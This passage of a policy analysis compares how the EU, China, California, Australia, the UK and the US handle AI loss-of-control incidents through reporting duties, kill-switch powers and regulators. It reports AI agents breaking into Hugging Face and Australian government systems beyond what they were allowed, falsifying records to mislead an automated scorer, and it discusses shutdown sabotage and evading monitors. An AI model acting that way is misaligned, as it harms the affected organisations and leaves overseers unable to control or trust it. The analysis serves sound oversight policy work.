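- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to elicit the deception

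The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The fictional cyberattack in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise kills 26 people. It would meet the threshold for a catastrophe only if it also seriously injured at least 25 others. Either way, the AI's developer would have to report it as a loss of control that caused death.

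OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to California, because nobody died or was hurt. The provision on deception is the only one that could apply, since some agents falsified records in a test that was not designed to elicit deception. But OpenAI could argue that misleading an automated scorer was not an attempt to get around OpenAI's controls. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents for days without a clear duty to tell the state.

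Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to report serious incidents, including some in which nobody is hurt. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, perhaps because a breach may still be spreading. The Code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

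Under both sets of rules, the reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident. In Australia, OpenAI's agent entered Services Australia and three other systems in June. The company became aware of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A five-day deadline would have removed most of the delay in telling the government, but none of the delay in discovering the incident. OpenAI also sent its warning to a low-level public inbox, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, so a deadline should come with a monitored address.

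On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation is only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of events that include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The prime minister has since gone further than the recommendation, but the deadline is still unclear.

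Another recommendation would extend reporting to near misses. Under this rule, OpenAI might have had to report the unauthorised message board it found in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. To encourage companies to report, the review suggests protections similar to the existing limits on how Australian agencies may use information shared by cyberattack victims. If these protections are too generous, they could make it harder to punish a careless company that reports promptly.

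An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed supplementing AI companies' own reports with independent safety auditors who have access to the companies' systems, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. An auditor might notice an escape that the developer had missed and so could not report. The committee would also require companies that train the most advanced models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to them.

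China has no reporting duty specific to loss of control, but its general cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours. The United States has no such federal duty. The AI Kill Switch Act would create one for serious AI failures and unexpected behaviour, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*.

### Power to stop a system

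The European Union has the strongest powers in force over general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model, evaluate it, and require its developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission holds these powers as a market regulator, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

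China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service. Like the EU's powers, this power mainly concerns products. The rules do not apply to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public.

American lawmakers have proposed but not enacted powers to stop an AI system. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would bar companies from releasing advanced models that had not gone through the Department of Energy's evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill might keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would do little about one that escaped during development.

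The AI Kill Switch Act deals directly with emergencies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to be able to block new requests, cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. The government would have no switch of its own, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use these measures after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

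Under the bill, an order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to disable one ability. The company would carry out the order itself and confirm that it had complied, and federal officials could check through audits and inspections. The company would also have to keep the model's weights and records, because a hurried shutdown could destroy evidence. The bill would prevent some of the confusion expected in a crisis because it settles who gives the order and who carries it out.

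Under the bill, the secretary could act if unintended conduct by an AI system caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic losses. The secretary could also act before anyone died, in response to behaviour such as sabotaging a shutdown, hiding actions from monitors or pursuing a goal the developer never intended. The last of these could also cover ordinary software faults, so much would depend on what officials judged proportionate.

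The bill covers only AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must also offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an unreleased model, so the secretary could not have ordered OpenAI to stop them unless a court read "technology" to include a company's other models.

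Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives two other objections, both from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and he fears that companies would do only the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. The first objection has some force, since OpenAI could begin shutting down its runs on the day of its alarm without waiting for an order. But a legal power is mainly useful when a company doesn't want to act. The second objection could apply to almost any safety rule, and the bill would not stop companies from doing more.

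The bill sets fines of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 1% of it in the same period, so the largest developers might find it cheaper to pay the fines for a while than to shut down their main product.

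In September Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act, without a full debate. It would require advanced models to have a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. The bill can still pass through the normal process, but it and the other bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

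The Trump administration has relied more on cooperation with companies. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order that allows the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced models before their release, according to Eastern Eye. In September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The appointment makes one official responsible for the subject but does not by itself give him the power to shut down a company's model.

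### Australia's move from existing agencies to a new regulator

Before the Medicare breach, Australia reasoned much like critics of a separate category. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing agencies remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, and a new AI Safety Institute tests models and advises them. The government now also plans a dedicated regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks or failed to report incidents quickly.

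Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government would consider for AI companies. Companies would have to keep systems secure during both development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. The security duty could cover research models, which the American bill may miss.

The most unusual recommendation is a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company if an AI model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Head Topics reports that the Medicare access broke no current Australian law, and police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computer crime laws generally require intent by a person, which is hard to establish when an AI agent chose the target itself.

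The proposed offence avoids that problem because it depends on what the company did beforehand. Australia already uses this approach for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would not have to prove that an AI system had intentions, and the company could not blame the system. Much would depend on what counts as reasonable. A court might accept that a company had done enough if it followed industry practice, even if that practice was poor.

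So far ministers have only agreed to consider the offence. The government expects to publish national AI standards by the end of 2026 and introduce legislation in 2027. It has not released the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Without the findings, it is harder for outsiders to judge whether the new rules would have prevented the breach.

### Where authority is missing

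| Government | Has named the risk | Requires reports of AI incidents | Can order a system to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, for models on its market |
| China | Yes | Under general cybersecurity rules | Yes, for services open to the public |
| California | Yes | Yes, mostly after somebody has been hurt | No, but it can seek fines |
| Australia | Yes, mainly as misalignment | Planned | Unclear, though a regulator is planned |
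| United Kingdom | Yes | No AI-specific duty | Only under general emergency powers |
| United States (federal) | In studies and bills, but no binding law on AI | No | No power written for the purpose |

Britain still has no law specific to AI, but its general emergency powers apply whatever the cause of the danger. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by cutting off food, energy or communications. A blackout caused by an escaped AI system would qualify. The powers are meant for disasters that have begun or are about to begin, so they would be hard to use against a model whose behaviour was alarming but had not yet endangered anybody.

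American emergency law depends more on having an enemy. Under the Communications Act, the president can close communications facilities if he proclaims that there is a war or a threat of war. If an AI system were spreading through American networks with no state behind it, he would have to stretch the meaning of war or find another legal power. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a power based on the danger itself, which is a better solution than stretching the meaning of war.

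The largest gap in these rules is their coverage of models that companies have not released. European, Chinese and proposed American powers mostly apply once a product is on the market or open to the public, but the Hugging Face break-in began inside a laboratory. California goes furthest, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. But an agent can do a lot of damage in three months, and the office that receives the summaries has no power to stop a model.

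Every power to order a shutdown depends on a company that can carry out the order. There may be no such company if an agent runs on stolen servers or uses a downloaded model. Neither Hawley and Blumenthal's bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act solves this problem, the one that most worries people who argue for recognizing a third class of threat.

Dependence on automation gets much less attention in these measures. The EU AI Act comes closest to dealing with it by requiring developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and stop them, and so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. Those duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they do not require an organisation to keep enough trained staff to manage without the system. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials tell a developer to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version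 of the model. That could help a hospital through a shutdown, provided the backup did not have the same fault.
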